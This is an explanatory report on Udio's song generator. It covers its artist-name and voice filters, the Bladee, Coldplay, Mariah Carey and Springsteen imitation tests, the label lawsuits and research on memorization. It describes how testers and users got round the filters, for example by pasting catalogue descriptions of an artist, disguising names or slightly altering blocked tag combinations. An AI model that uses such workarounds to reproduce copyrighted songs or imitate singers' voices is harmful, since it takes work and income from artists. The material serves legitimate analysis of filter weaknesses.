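# Udio's artist-name filters and the reproduction of copyrighted songs

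## How Udio handled prompts, and where its safeguards acted

Udio is an online service that turns a written description into a song with instruments, lyrics and vocals. Uncharted Labs, a New York company that does business as Udio, opened it to the public on 10 April 2024. Four former Google DeepMind researchers and Andrew Sanchez had founded the company the previous December. David Ding, one of the researchers, was its first chief executive, and Sanchez now holds the post. The company began with $10 million from investors including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the musicians will.i.am and Common. The service was free at first, and Udio added subscriptions at $10 to $30 a month in May 2024. It was soon producing an average of ten songs a second, according to Music Business Worldwide's May 2026 interview *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*.

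### From recordings to a model

Udio has not published the design of its model, but the general method is well known. A developer collects a very large number of recordings along with text about them, such as genre, mood and lyrics, and converts the audio into a compact numerical form. Freethink's *New AI music generator makes songs from text prompts* outlines one common approach, in which software cuts the music into small units (tokens) and the model learns to predict which tokens belong together and in what order. Other systems use diffusion, in which the model learns to strip noise from a scrambled signal until music remains. Many do this on compressed audio because, as the magazine Sound On Sound explains, that takes far less computing. Either way, training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, which make up the finished model. The words in a prompt then make the model more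 likely to produce sounds similar to those they accompanied in training.

In the interview, Sanchez says Udio first exposes the model to unlabelled music, then to labelled examples ("this is jazz"), until it has an abstract grasp of how music works. He rejects the idea that such a model is a giant sampling machine that stitches together snippets of old records. The record companies that sued Udio allege in UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025) that it copied millions of recordings, cleaned and encoded them, and fed them to its models. Udio has admitted in court that it took training audio from YouTube, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’*.

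A recorded song normally carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and words, and usually belongs to a songwriter or publisher. The other covers the sound recording, meaning one particular recorded performance, and usually belongs to a record label. Someone who sings "Yesterday" at home and posts the result has used the composition but not the Beatles' recording. Under US law, a new recording that imitates an old one without copying its actual sounds, known as a soundalike, does not infringe the copyright in the old recording, however close the imitation, though it may well infringe the copyright in the composition. Neither copyright covers a singer's voice itself. In the United States, rights of publicity are the main protection for a voice, and Sanchez pointed out that they vary from state to state.

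### One request, step by step

Udio's original user guide, a copy of which is on the Chinese AI site WaytoAGI, described a prompt as a mixture of free text and tags. One of its examples asked for warm, mellow jazz about rain in summer and ended with the words "in the style of Billie Holiday". The guide thus invited users to name artists, but it also said that Udio did not generate songs in artists' voices and that "under the hood" it replaced the style reference with a set of relevant tags.

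That substitution is the artist-name filter. Freethink reported that a user who asked at launch for a song "in the style of Taylor Swift" got a message saying that Udio does not "generate artist likeness without permission". The message also listed the terms that would replace her name, including "female vocalist" and "country pop". Udio then generated the song from the altered prompt. Suno, Udio's closest rival, instead refused prompts that named a real artist, according to *Songs Made to Order*, a newsletter article from April 2024. Udio occasionally refused prompts as well. When the South African technology site Hypertext tested it with Johnny Cash's name that month, Udio replaced the name with other terms, but it also answered one prompt with a moderation error.

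*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 20,519 songs that users published on Udio between May and October 2024. The metadata on the songs' public pages included the original prompt and tags, the processed versions, and a separate field for replaced names. It showed 1,000 replacements, covering 703 artists. Udio replaced the rapper XXXTentacion's name most often (26 times), followed by Drake's (19) and Taylor Swift's (18). It replaced Adele's name with "female vocalist, pop soul, adult contemporary, pop, blue-eyed soul, passionate, sad, sentimental".

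The filter caught variant spellings (Bjork and Björk) and did not always replace the same name with the same tags, so the researchers infer that it was more dynamic than a lookup table. Swift's tags at launch included country music, but the replacement the researchers print for her does not, and includes "alt-pop", "synthpop" and "2020s". The filter also replaced J. S. Bach's name, with "classical music, baroque music", although his compositions are in the public domain. It therefore apparently looked for names regardless of whether anyone still held rights in the music.

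By default, Udio also rewrote the rest of the prompt, translating it into tags that its model handled well and dropping what did not fit. *Manual Mode*, a guide by Udio users, gives the example of a request for an American accent. The tagging system dropped the request because it did not recognise accents, although the model could usually follow it. Udio never explained whether name replacement and prompt rewriting were separate programs. Casini and colleagues found a field for an "optimized prompt" that seemed to overlap with the field for replaced tags, which suggests that the two were at least closely connected.

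Next, the user could write lyrics, ask for an instrumental, or have Udio generate the lyrics. At launch, Udio used OpenAI's ChatGPT to generate them, according to Rolling Stone India's *AI-Music Arms Race*, so those lyrics came from a different system than the music. The music model then generated two clips of about 32 seconds each, which the user could extend or remix.

### What a filter on words can and cannot do

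Udio also let users skip the rewriting with Manual Mode. According to the users' guide, "you interface with the model directly" in this mode, and the prompt is left unchanged. Results were less reliable because the model received prompts exactly as users wrote them. Udio's official advice page, *Prompt Like a Master*, describes the mode a little differently, as one that takes exact tags and no free text and "avoids automatic refinements". It is unclear from either source whether the artist-name filter stayed on. Udio shut Manual Mode down in April 2024 and later restored it.

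With or without Manual Mode, the artist-name filter changed only the input, not the model's parameters. Any links the model had learned between a description and the sound of particular records therefore remained. Deleting "Adele" from a prompt stops the name from triggering those links, but the replacement tags may still trigger them because they are meant to describe Adele's music. The more accurate the tags are, the more closely they point to her. Udio could have chosen vaguer tags, but the songs would then have been further from what users had asked for. One user reportedly got songs that sounded like the rapper Bladee by typing in descriptions of his music from a record-rating website. To remove the learned material from the model, Udio would have had to alter the parameters, most directly by training again on different recordings. Otherwise, it could check the finished audio and withhold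 anything too close to existing recordings.

Two of Udio's founders nonetheless presented the filter as a protection against copying, telling the trade publication Music Ally in April 2024 that Udio had "very strong artist filters" to make sure it did not "regurgitate" copyrighted material. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed training data, quotes the statement in his column *Yes… Udio's output resembles copyrighted music, too* before describing his own experiments. Filtering names makes it harder to ask for a copy, but the model may still produce one, because its output depends on its parameters and on everything else in the prompt.

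Ding told Rolling Stone at launch that Udio used an AI system to filter out voices "too similar to some existing artists". He admitted that the filter was "not perfect" after the magazine obtained two songs in a voice very like Tom Petty's. A filter that compares voices would not catch a copied melody sung in an unfamiliar voice. Ding also told Freethink that Udio had "extensive automated copyright filters" on its outputs, but he did not explain what they compared.

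Udio's documented safeguard for lyrics is a rule in its *Answers to common copyright-related questions* that forbids users to put existing lyrics into a song unless they own them or have permission. Udio warns that it may close the accounts of repeat infringers. Its public guidance describes no program that compares lyrics with existing songs, whether a user typed them or a language model wrote them. Ding's "copyright filters" may have included one, but if so, it missed obvious cases. Newton-Rex watched Udio detect and replace a band's name in a prompt and then produce a song with Coldplay's words in it. The rule for users did not cover this case, because Udio had supplied the words itself. Perhaps the name filter cleaned only the instructions for the music model, while the lyric writer still received the original prompt, or perhaps the rest of the prompt was enough to identify the song.

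### Audio as a prompt, and the Audible Magic partnership

By June 2024, paying subscribers could upload recordings as well as type prompts. In 2025 Udio added Styles, a tool that reuses the style of existing audio. A user chooses one or two references, marks a passage of up to 32 seconds and sets how strongly it should shape the new song, with 80 percent as the default. Udio's instructions list instrumentation, tempo, song structure and "vocalist tone" among the features the tool draws on. A user can therefore supply a clip of a singer instead of typing the singer's name, which leaves an artist-name filter with no name to detect.

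Udio relied on other safeguards for uploads. Users had to hold the rights to whatever they uploaded, and they could not publish on Udio any song made from an upload. Under the same instructions, however, they could still share such a song by link, or download it and share it elsewhere.

In April 2025 Udio announced a partnership with Audible Magic, a Californian company whose software recognises recordings for social networks and other platforms. The announcement focused on one of the partnership's two functions, the marking of outputs. Audible Magic (2025) said it would take an audio fingerprint of each song "at the time of generation" and store it in a database. A streaming service that later receives the song can look it up and learn that it came from Udio. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management* reported that the system would arrive over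 the following months. Registration helps with labelling and with rules about distribution, but it does not by itself establish whether a new song resembles an old one, and a close imitation can be registered like any other track.

The other function is to check uploads. In a court filing of August 2026, Udio stated that it had worked with Audible Magic "to create guardrails to prevent users from uploading content" that they do not own. Such a check normally compares a fingerprint of the clip with fingerprints of known recordings, so it can miss a new performance of an existing composition. If a user plays a famous melody on the piano and uploads the result, there may be no recording for the clip to match. The filing does not include a start date for the upload check or figures on how much it stops. In the same filing, Udio calls the marking of outputs a "watermark", which strictly means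 a signal hidden in the audio itself, whereas the 2025 announcement referred to fingerprints.

### After the Universal deal

The largest change to the product came from a legal settlement. On 30 October 2025 Universal Music Group (2025) announced that it had settled its lawsuit against Udio and licensed recorded music and publishing to the company, covering the copyrights in both recordings and compositions. A new platform trained on authorised music would launch in 2026, and until then the existing service would continue as a "walled garden", with "fingerprinting, filtering, and other measures". Neither company specified what the filtering would catch.

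Users first noticed the walled garden when downloads stopped the same day. In *A New Era of Music*, Sanchez told subscribers that he hated to remove the feature and offered them extra credits. Bloomberg's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that under the new terms, subscribers could no longer put their songs on streaming services or use them in personal content. Many left, according to WBUR (2026). Unlike the filters, the walled garden works by restricting distribution, so an imitation that gets past the filters still has no easy way onto Spotify, where it could compete with the original.

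Udio then signed licences with Warner Music Group and several independent rights holders, while Sony Music continued to sue. Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* (2026) describes the app Udio plans to build on these licences, in which fans will remix, cover and reimagine songs by their favourite artists, with royalties going to the music's owners. Artists' names, which the old filter removed from prompts, will become the main thing users ask for. Only artists who have opted in will be available, and they will set limits on what users may do. When Sanchez spoke to Music Business Worldwide on 19 May 2026, the new platform was still due "later this year". He said songs would have to stay on the platform, though a way to take them out might come in two years or five.

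Sanchez justified the plan by saying that generic music was a low priority for Udio's users and that "90+ percent" of them came to ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or a favourite song. In the metadata that Casini and colleagues collected, replaced names appear 1,000 times in 20,519 songs, or about 5 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers saw only songs that users chose to publish and counted only names that the filter caught. They would have missed a prompt that described an artist without the name or asked for a particular song. Their data and his remark are also two years apart. Sanchez, however, offered no data, and he was promoting a product that depends on this demand. The true share probably lies between the two figures. Even a share well below 90 percent would mean that the artist-name filter got in the way of something many customers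 wanted and gave them a reason to look for a way around it.

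## Tests that produced close imitations of songs and voices

On 18 April 2024, eight days after Udio's launch, Newton-Rex published songs he had generated with it to work out what music the company had trained its model on. He had tested Suno in the same way a couple of weeks earlier. Udio did not disclose its training data, so he looked for traces of well-known songs in its output. He mostly described bands by country, decade and genre, with wordplay on their names, rather than naming them. In some tests he entered the lyrics himself and compared the music with the original, while in others he let Udio write the lyrics and compared the words.

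### Melodies for altered lyrics

For the melody tests, Newton-Rex entered lyrics from famous songs, often slightly altered. He then wrote short passages of the generated song and the original in musical notation, both in the key of C, so readers could compare them note by note.

The closest match was with ABBA's "Dancing Queen". Where ABBA sing "you can jive", the Udio song had "we can jive" on the same pitches, with the same upward figure on the last word. The rhythm differed only in a small syncopation on "can", and the harmony vocal used all but one of ABBA's notes. Several other songs resembled parts of the Beatles' "Yesterday". One had almost the same vocal rhythm as the line that ends "I believe in yesterday" and some of the original's characteristic chord changes. The likeness to Natalie Imbruglia's "Torn" consisted of a five-note pattern, with three repeated notes at the top of the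 singer's range and two repeated one step lower.

Some of these matches are much better evidence than others. Anyone who sets the words of "Yesterday" to music has to fit the same syllables and stresses, so the lyrics Newton-Rex typed could account for part of the similarity in rhythm. Lyrics explain much less of the ABBA passage, where the melody and harmony also match. The "Torn" match is a pattern of only two pitches, which could easily occur by chance. Newton-Rex acknowledged that Udio might have produced the ABBA phrase without that part of "Dancing Queen" in its training data. He did not report how many songs he had generated to find these examples, so his column shows that Udio could produce close imitations but not how often it did.

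### Lyrics that Udio supplied

Udio supplied the lyrics by default. In variously worded prompts, Newton-Rex described a band and asked for the opening of one of its famous songs, "continued in a new way". He found it "pretty easy" to get copyrighted lyrics this way. Four of the songs he published contained words from Coldplay's "Yellow", two had words from "Dancing Queen" and two had words by Oasis. Others drew on "Yesterday", Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" and the Eagles' "Hotel California". Coldplay's words still appeared when the artist-name filter replaced the band's name, and in one test the filter replaced the name for only one of two generations.

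Newton-Rex had asked for part of an existing song, so these results do not show what an ordinary user would get by accident. They also provide little evidence about the music model, because the lyrics came from a separate language model, which could have learned the words of "Yellow" from a lyrics website without processing any audio. These distinctions made no difference to the songwriters, because Udio had still produced a finished song with their words in it.

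Newton-Rex judged some further likenesses by ear alone. One of the singers in the Coldplay tests sounded "particularly familiar" to him, and a song on the profile of David Ding, Udio's chief executive at the time, reminded him of the vocal group Take 6. The prompt for another song on the profile asked for the style of the Beatles by name, and he thought the imitation "quite successful". The filter should have replaced the name. In one of the Coldplay tests where it replaced a name, the original prompt did not appear beside the finished song. The Beatles prompt was still visible, perhaps because Ding made the song before Udio added the filter, or because the filter missed the name.

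### A rapper's voice from a catalogue description

The day before the column appeared, a user of the social network X posted a screen recording of a simpler method. The user copied the descriptive terms for *Icedancer*, an album by the Swedish rapper Bladee, from RateYourMusic, a website where listeners rate and describe records, and pasted them into Udio. The resulting song had a voice very similar to Bladee's.

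The major record labels describe the episode in UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), which began their lawsuit against Udio that June. They say the post drew a million views and that others replied with imitations made the same way, including one of the American rapper Future. Listeners judged these voices by ear, and people who tried the method and failed had little reason to post about it. Still, results for more than one artist make chance a less likely explanation.

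According to the labels, Udio removed several of the songs within three hours and temporarily shut down Manual Mode, which passes a user's words to the model unchanged, to stop people from using the technique. In its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024), Udio admitted that it had temporarily shut down Manual Mode "on or around April 17, 2024", but denied the rest of the allegation, including the removals and the reason for the shutdown. It took the same position in its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026). The date makes it very likely that the shutdown was connected to the viral post. Without Manual Mode, the method would have been less direct but might still have worked.

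### The Sync My Music video and the "bug"

On 15 May 2024 the YouTube channel Sync My Music published a video titled *Is Udio Reproducing Copyrighted Songs?* Its presenter played examples and said they "might be an indication" that Udio had trained on copyrighted recordings. The labels cite the video for songs that resemble Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You".

According to UMG Recordings, Udio replied that the creator had "simply exploited a bug in the system that we already fixed". Udio later accepted in court that these words appear in the video, so it had apparently replied before the video went online. Udio did not identify the bug in the quoted reply. Retesting after the fix could have shown whether the model still produced the song. The labels reported twelve imitations of it the following month but did not say whether these dated from before or after the fix.

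### How the labels tested Udio

The labels set out to show that particular recordings were in Udio's training data. Their prompts combined details of a famous recording, such as its decade, subject and genre, with a description of the artist. The labels also supplied the lyrics, usually the original ones, "so as to more easily surface" similarities in melody and rhythm. This let them examine the music that Udio set to known words. Because the labels had typed the lyrics themselves, the copied words in these songs are not evidence against Udio.

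One example of the labels' method is "Subliminal Hysteria", a song generated when they asked for something close to Green Day's "American Idiot". 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* describes the singer performing the whole first verse of "American Idiot", followed by a chorus of "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". The labels had presumably typed that sentence as filler.

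To compare the music, the labels printed transcriptions of passages from the Udio songs and the originals. They transposed each original into the key of the Udio song, then marked notes in red if both pitch and rhythm matched and in orange if only one did. This is more exact than an impression of similarity, and anyone who reads music can check it. But the labels chose which passages to transcribe, and the colours do not show how many notes would typically match between two unrelated soul ballads.

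### "My Girl" and "All I Want for Christmas Is You"

For the Temptations' hit "My Girl", the labels typed some of its lyrics and the prompt "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop". Nearly every word of the prompt is a clue to the song. "Tempting" alludes to the group's name, "smokey" to Smokey Robinson, who co-wrote the song, and "hitsville" to the Detroit headquarters of its label, Motown.

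Udio returned a song titled "Sunshine Melody". In the section they compared, the labels found the same chords as in "My Girl" and a very similar melody and backing vocals. The backing vocals are the most telling similarity, because typing the lead singer's words does not determine what the other voices sing. The labels obtained two more songs resembling "My Girl", titled "Tempting Melody" and "My Tempting Girl", so the first was not an isolated result.

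The most complete copy was of Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". The labels say that twelve Udio songs contain portions of it. To generate the one they describe in detail, they entered Carey's lyrics, a disguised spelling of her name, and a description of her as a Grammy-winning singer with a remarkable vocal range. They say its chords and melody are virtually identical to the original on every line but one, and that even that line keeps to the style of the recording. 404 Media called the song a "near identical clone". For the other eleven, the labels claim only melodic similarities and elements of the recording's style and of Carey's voice. A match across nearly all the lines of a song is much harder to attribute to chance or to the rhythm of the words than a match on one phrase.

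The labels reported shorter or looser matches with many other recordings, including these:

| Recording | Details in the prompt | Likeness the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Green Day, "American Idiot" | Genre, state, year and the producer's name | One line with an identical melody, another virtually identical |
| Frank Sinatra, "My Way" | Genre, year, title, and the names of the singer and a composer | One phrase virtually identical, two very similar, one moved up a step |
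| Michael Jackson, "Billie Jean" | Year, genres, and a description of the singer | Similar rhythm and melodic shape, starting on a different note of the scale |
| The Beach Boys, "I Get Around" | The band's home town, founding year and style | The title phrase in the original's style |

The Beach Boys prompt also asked for a song about vibrations, which points to "Good Vibrations", but Udio produced a passage from "I Get Around", sung with that song's lyrics. Apparently the lyrics, more than the description, determined which tune Udio imitated. That makes the labels' method effective at getting Udio to imitate a particular song, but the results do not show what happens when a user types only a description.

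The labels' ABBA example uses the prompt that Newton-Rex had published two months earlier, and it contains the same phrase, "we can jive". It may even be the same song. At most it repeats his test, so it should not count as a separate discovery.

The labels acknowledged that their test only "sometimes" reveals a recording, and they did not say how many attempts failed. The *Sony v Udio amended complaint* (2025) repeats their account of the method and the "My Girl" example almost word for word, so these results apply to the service as it was in the spring of 2024. Later versions of the model may behave differently.

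Udio objected that the labels' lawyers had "flagrantly violated" its terms of service by typing in the words of "My Way". That may be true, but it has no bearing on what the model can produce. Udio also told the court that it had "implemented technical measures" against prompts containing copyrighted lyrics. Yet the labels had typed in lyrics from some of the best-known songs in pop music and received finished songs, so either Udio introduced the measures after the tests or the measures failed to catch even obvious cases.

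### Springsteen's and Jackson's voices

In other examples, the labels objected to the imitation of a singer's voice rather than a tune. They wrote that "even the biggest Bruce Springsteen fan" would struggle to tell his real voice from the one in two Udio songs, "Reveries of the Boss" and "Throne of Stone". The prompt for "Throne of Stone" used wordplay on Springsteen's name, while the one for "Reveries of the Boss" included the name itself. The labels do not say whether the filter missed the name or replaced it with tags that produced much the same voice. When they sued, "Reveries of the Boss" was on Spotify and Amazon's music service, where it could compete with Springsteen's own records.

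A request for a Motown song about "my girl", with a male singer, produced "Hello to My Queen", which the labels said appears to contain the voice of the young Michael Jackson. A prompt that gave only a decade, a genre and Jackson's nickname produced "Echo's Dance", in which the labels said they heard the older Jackson. The Motown prompt is more troubling for Udio because it doesn't refer to Jackson personally, and an ordinary user might well type something like it. Similarly, a request for 1970s English progressive rock about saving the whale produced a voice that the labels likened to that of Jon Anderson, the singer of the band Yes.

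Such prompts contain no artist name for a filter to remove. Udio's voice filter should still have caught the results, but if the labels have identified the voices correctly, it missed imitations of some of the most recognisable singers in pop.

The evidence for the voices is weaker than for the melodies. The labels offered no notation for the voices and relied on the recordings, writing that "one need only listen". Listeners who have just read Springsteen's name are primed to hear his voice. Blind tests, in which people name the singer without any hint, or a comparison by voice-recognition software would have been more convincing.

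### An independent musician's test

The artists in all these tests were well known, at least to their fans. Zachary Bishop, an independent electronic musician from Indianola, Iowa, who releases music as Zanther, alleges that Udio also copied his much less famous work. *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) describes his claims, drawing on a report of the lawsuit by Music Business Worldwide.

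Bishop says that in August 2025 he asked Udio for a song in the style of Zanther and typed nothing else. Udio returned a track called "Electric Reverie". Bishop says about 30 seconds of it substantially reproduce the chorus of his 2024 song "Tidal Wave". On 15 June 2026 he tried three more prompts, each naming one of his songs. He says the lead synthesizer line in one result had a note progression substantially similar to that of his "Under City Lights". Boles reports no matching passage for the other two songs, "Bad Boy" and "Bite".

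Bishop says the output had the synth-pop sound of "Tidal Wave", although none of the four prompts mentioned a genre, tempo or instrument. The genre alone is weak evidence that the model had processed his music, because "Zanther" sounds like the name of an electronic act and a model that had never processed his music might also produce synth-pop. A matching chorus would be much stronger evidence, since Bishop could hardly have steered Udio towards it without describing the music. It would also suggest a gap in the artist-name filter, which may block the names of famous artists but miss obscure ones, leaving lesser-known musicians with less protection.

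These remain allegations, and no court has yet ruled on the comparison. Music Business Worldwide reported no response from Udio. Bishop filed his suit on 4 December 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of Iowa, on his own behalf, not as a class action. He accuses Udio of deliberately copying four of his songs to train its model, getting around YouTube's download protections to obtain them, and stripping his name, the titles and the copyright notices from its copies.

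Bishop is seeking up to $150,000 per song, the legal maximum for wilful infringement, or $600,000 for all four. The claims about YouTube's protections and the missing credits carry separate damages of $200 to $2,500 for each circumvention and $2,500 to $25,000 for each removal. He has not said how many violations he alleges, so these damages cannot be totalled. He also wants the court to order Udio to stop using his songs and destroy every copy, including any in model weights (the trained parameters) derived from his music, "to the extent necessary to stop the infringement". Such an order might force Udio to retrain at least part of its model.

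## What a close imitation shows about memorization

Bishop's lawsuit raises the possibility that Udio's model weights contain copies of songs. Whether a close imitation proves this depends on what it shares with the original. Reports about Udio often don't distinguish between similarities in the recorded sound, the melody, the lyrics, and the voice or style.

### Sound, melody, lyrics and voice

A model would have to have memorized a recording to reproduce its actual sounds, down to the drum hits and breaths of one take. Neither Newton-Rex nor the labels claimed to have shown Udio doing this. The closest known cases come from its rival Suno. *The Artist is Present* (Coelho, 2025) cites Suno songs that contained the audio tag of the producer CashMoneyAP or the vocal signature of the singer Jason Derulo. Such tags recur across many tracks, so a model can memorize a tag without memorizing any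 one song.

A long, distinctive melody is hard to reproduce without memorization, but the model could have learned it from any performance, including a cover. It can reproduce a few notes without having memorized them. If copied lyrics came from outside the music model, they are not evidence of what it memorized.

A model can imitate a singer's voice or style without memorizing any particular song, by learning what dozens of the singer's recordings have in common. Coelho tested Udio with descriptions of artists' work and judged the results by ear. Several outputs had a voice he found unmistakably similar to that of Justin Vernon, who records as Bon Iver. The likeness is fair evidence that Udio was trained on Vernon's recordings, but weak evidence that it memorized a song. Coelho considers it the most direct evidence that the recordings were in the training data, but does not claim that Udio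 copied any passage verbatim.

### Memorization without overfitting

A model has memorized a song if it retains the song in a form that lets it produce a close copy. Overfitting is a broader fault, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it performs poorly on new data. UMG Recordings and the other labels accused Udio of overfitting. In their example, a user asks an overfitted model for "a jazz song about New York" and gets a song very similar to one of the jazz tracks in the model's training data. Udio denied the whole allegation in April 2026.

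A model can memorize some songs without overfitting overall, because overfitting is measured as an average. Developers look for it by comparing how well a model predicts its training data with how well it predicts music it has never processed. If a model trained on two million songs had memorized a thousand of them, those songs would be 0.05 percent of the total, too few to change the average much.

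Those thousand would probably include the most famous songs. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (Messina, Ronchini and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on image generators has identified duplicates in the training data and very specific prompts as the main causes of memorization. Udio got training audio from YouTube, where a hit song appears as an official video, a lyric video, live versions and many re-uploads. If Udio left such copies in, training on each one made the model more likely to produce the same notes. The labels' prompts were also very specific, with dates, genres and lyrics.

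Selective memorization fits the labels' evidence better than general overfitting does. The labels wrote that Udio "frequently" produced strong resemblances, but their own test worked only "sometimes". In a second lawsuit, filed in July 2026, Sony Music described the testing as "painstaking trial and error", which a badly overfitted model should not have needed. Sony kept the overfitting allegation but added that Udio's models had "indelibly memorized" its recordings "irrespective of any overfitting issue". That claim goes well beyond what the tests showed, because the lawsuit covers 30,117 recordings and the labels had published imitations of only a small number of songs. A recording can be in the training data without the model being able to reproduce it.

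### From likeness to training

The labels argued that such close similarity "would be impossible" if Udio had not trained on their recordings. Udio denied this too. Newton-Rex had more cautiously listed three possible explanations: chance, training on copyrighted music with a licence, and training on it without one.

Licensed training is the easiest explanation to set aside. The labels say they gave no permission, and Udio's licence from Universal came 18 months after Newton-Rex's tests. One of Udio's defences is that its use was "validly licensed by express or implied license", but it names no licence. That leaves chance and unlicensed training. Even ruling out chance would not show that Udio trained on the labels' recordings, because a model could learn the tune of "My Girl" from a wedding band's version on YouTube. This matters because the labels sued over recordings, not compositions.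 Sony's later search of the training data addressed more directly whether Udio had used the labels' recordings.

The lyrics that the testers typed in also complicate the inference. They constrain the rhythm and may cue a memorized tune. If they do cue one, the resemblance is evidence of memorization, but a less specific prompt might never bring out the tune.

In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) studied how much lyrics alone can convey about the artist. They gave ACE-Step 1.5, a song generator whose parameters are public, the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, with any mentions of the artists' own names disguised. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified the right artist 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for a classifier using only word frequencies and 1 percent for guessing. Much less of this information reached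 the finished audio. A classifier identified the artist from that audio 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.9 percent for the original recordings.

The researchers also used software that recognises cover versions to compare each generated song with all 2,000 originals. The right original was among the ten closest for 2.2 percent of the songs, against 0.5 percent by chance. The figure rose to 5.5 percent when ACE-Step's language model first wrote a description of the song from its lyrics. The lyrics therefore make the music more like the original, though usually not enough for the software to find it. Some of the effect may come simply from the two songs having the same words.

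When the researchers listened to songs made with these descriptions, they heard more of the original's music but often a different kind of voice or different instruments. They suggest that ACE-Step may be reproducing covers from its training data. They could not check this because the model's developers have not documented that data.

### The odds of a chance match

Chance is a more plausible explanation for a match when the tester accepts matches with many famous phrases rather than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each note of a melody has three likely choices, so a ten-note phrase has 3^10 = 59,049 possible forms. If a tester generates 1,000 songs and compares one phrase from each with a single famous phrase, the expected number of chance matches is 1,000 ÷ 59,049, or about 0.017. If the tester accepts a match with any of 1,000 famous phrases, the expected number is about 17.

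A match with the song a tester was aiming at is much stronger evidence of memorization than a match with whatever old hit comes to mind. The labels' lyrics and prompts usually identified a target song in advance, and many of the matches occurred on the same words as in the original.

Longer matches are also stronger evidence of memorization. A five-note phrase like the one from "Torn" has only 243 possible forms, so about four in 1,000 songs would match it by chance. A twenty-note phrase has about 3.5 billion, so chance is not a serious explanation for the near-complete copy of "All I Want for Christmas Is You". ABBA's "you can jive" is only a few notes long, so its melody alone is weak evidence. The harmony part also matches, which strengthens the case, but less than a wholly independent match would, because harmony parts often move with the melody.

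Songwriters favour small steps, repeated notes and the notes of the underlying chord, and a model trained on their songs learns the same patterns. Chance matches with conventional phrases are therefore more common than a calculation that assumes random notes would suggest, and matches with unusual phrases are rarer.

The odds of a chance match also depend on the number of failed attempts, which neither Newton-Rex nor the labels reported. On the same assumptions, a tester would need to generate about 59,000 songs to expect one chance match with a chosen ten-note phrase. That is about a year's allowance of clips on Udio's original $30 plan. The labels could have opened several accounts, but they are unlikely to have generated that many songs for each target. Not knowing the number of failed attempts therefore does little to make chance a better explanation for the long matches.

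It matters far more for estimating how often ordinary users would get a close imitation. Coelho gives a rough idea of this frequency for voices and styles. He typically generated 5 to 10 outputs per prompt, and sometimes needed 10 to 15 before a clear likeness appeared. Most outputs were generic. Copies of whole melodies may well be rarer, because he was looking for a looser resemblance.

### How researchers look for copies

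Few developers measure memorization in the music models they release, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Google tested its MusicLM model for memorization in 2023, and the developers of YuE, an open song generator, followed Google's example in 2025.

Because audio fingerprints can miss new performances, researchers also use embeddings, lists of numbers that software computes so that similar pieces of music get similar lists. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) introduced MiRA, a tool that combines four measures, including one for recognising covers. It can detect copying that takes up more than 10 percent of a clip, or three seconds, and in most of the cases examined it responded to 5 percent. Users have to decide how much similarity counts as copying. The tutorial cites a 2024 study in which comparing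 spectrograms, which chart a sound's frequencies over time, revealed memorization more reliably than searching by embeddings. The same study found more memorization when training sets were smaller.

*YuE* (2025) describes a test designed to encourage copying. The developers gave the model 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics, then compared 1,200 outputs with 1,200 training samples. The highest similarity scores were well below those between known covers, and were moderate even compared with those between songs of the same genre. The developers concluded that YuE recombines musical patterns rather than reproducing whole songs. However, Vohra and colleagues cite later research in which YuE replicated popular songs when given only their exact lyrics.

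The two findings are compatible if YuE memorized only a few songs. The developers' description suggests that they compared every output with every training sample, a total of 1.44 million pairs. They analyzed the top 1 percent, or 14,400 pairs, and a few dozen copies could easily go unnoticed among them.

*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) counts a generated melody as memorized if it is very close to one training melody and clearly further from the next closest. This rule excludes stock phrases, because they resemble many songs. But it could fail for famous songs. If the training data includes ten covers of "My Girl", a perfect copy would have ten near neighbours and be mistaken for a stock phrase.

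Another approach compares songs that were in the training data with songs that were not. In a preliminary analysis, *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) found that the output resembled songs in the training data more closely. The gap was only moderate, because a prompt describing a song makes the output resemble it whether or not the model trained on it. The labels' tests lacked this control, which the labels could have added by repeating their procedure with songs released after Udio had trained its model. If those songs had produced equally close matches, the prompts and lyrics would have been a more likely cause than memorization.

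None of these results necessarily applies to Udio. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), which found little unexplained copying in its own model, warns that memorization depends on both the model and its training data, so a different catalogue needs a new audit. Its counts are also minimums, because the researchers left out bass and drums and examined only the training tracks their search software flagged. Measuring memorization in Udio properly would require access to its model and training data.

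### Filtering songs or removing them

Filtering prompts is easy, but the results from Vohra and colleagues show that lyrics may still identify an artist whose name has been removed. Coelho reports that from mid-2024 Udio also increasingly blocked combinations of descriptive tags associated with particular artists, but that minor changes to a prompt often got past the block. Small changes can also get past filters on lyrics, because some models respond to the sound of words as well as their spelling.

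Checking the finished audio works however the user phrased the request, but a strict check also blocks songs that copied nothing. At ten songs a second, Udio was producing 864,000 a day. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, blocking every song whose ten-note phrase matched any of 1,000 famous phrases would stop about 14,600 songs a day that matched by chance. Requiring longer matches would avoid most of these chance matches but let short copies through.

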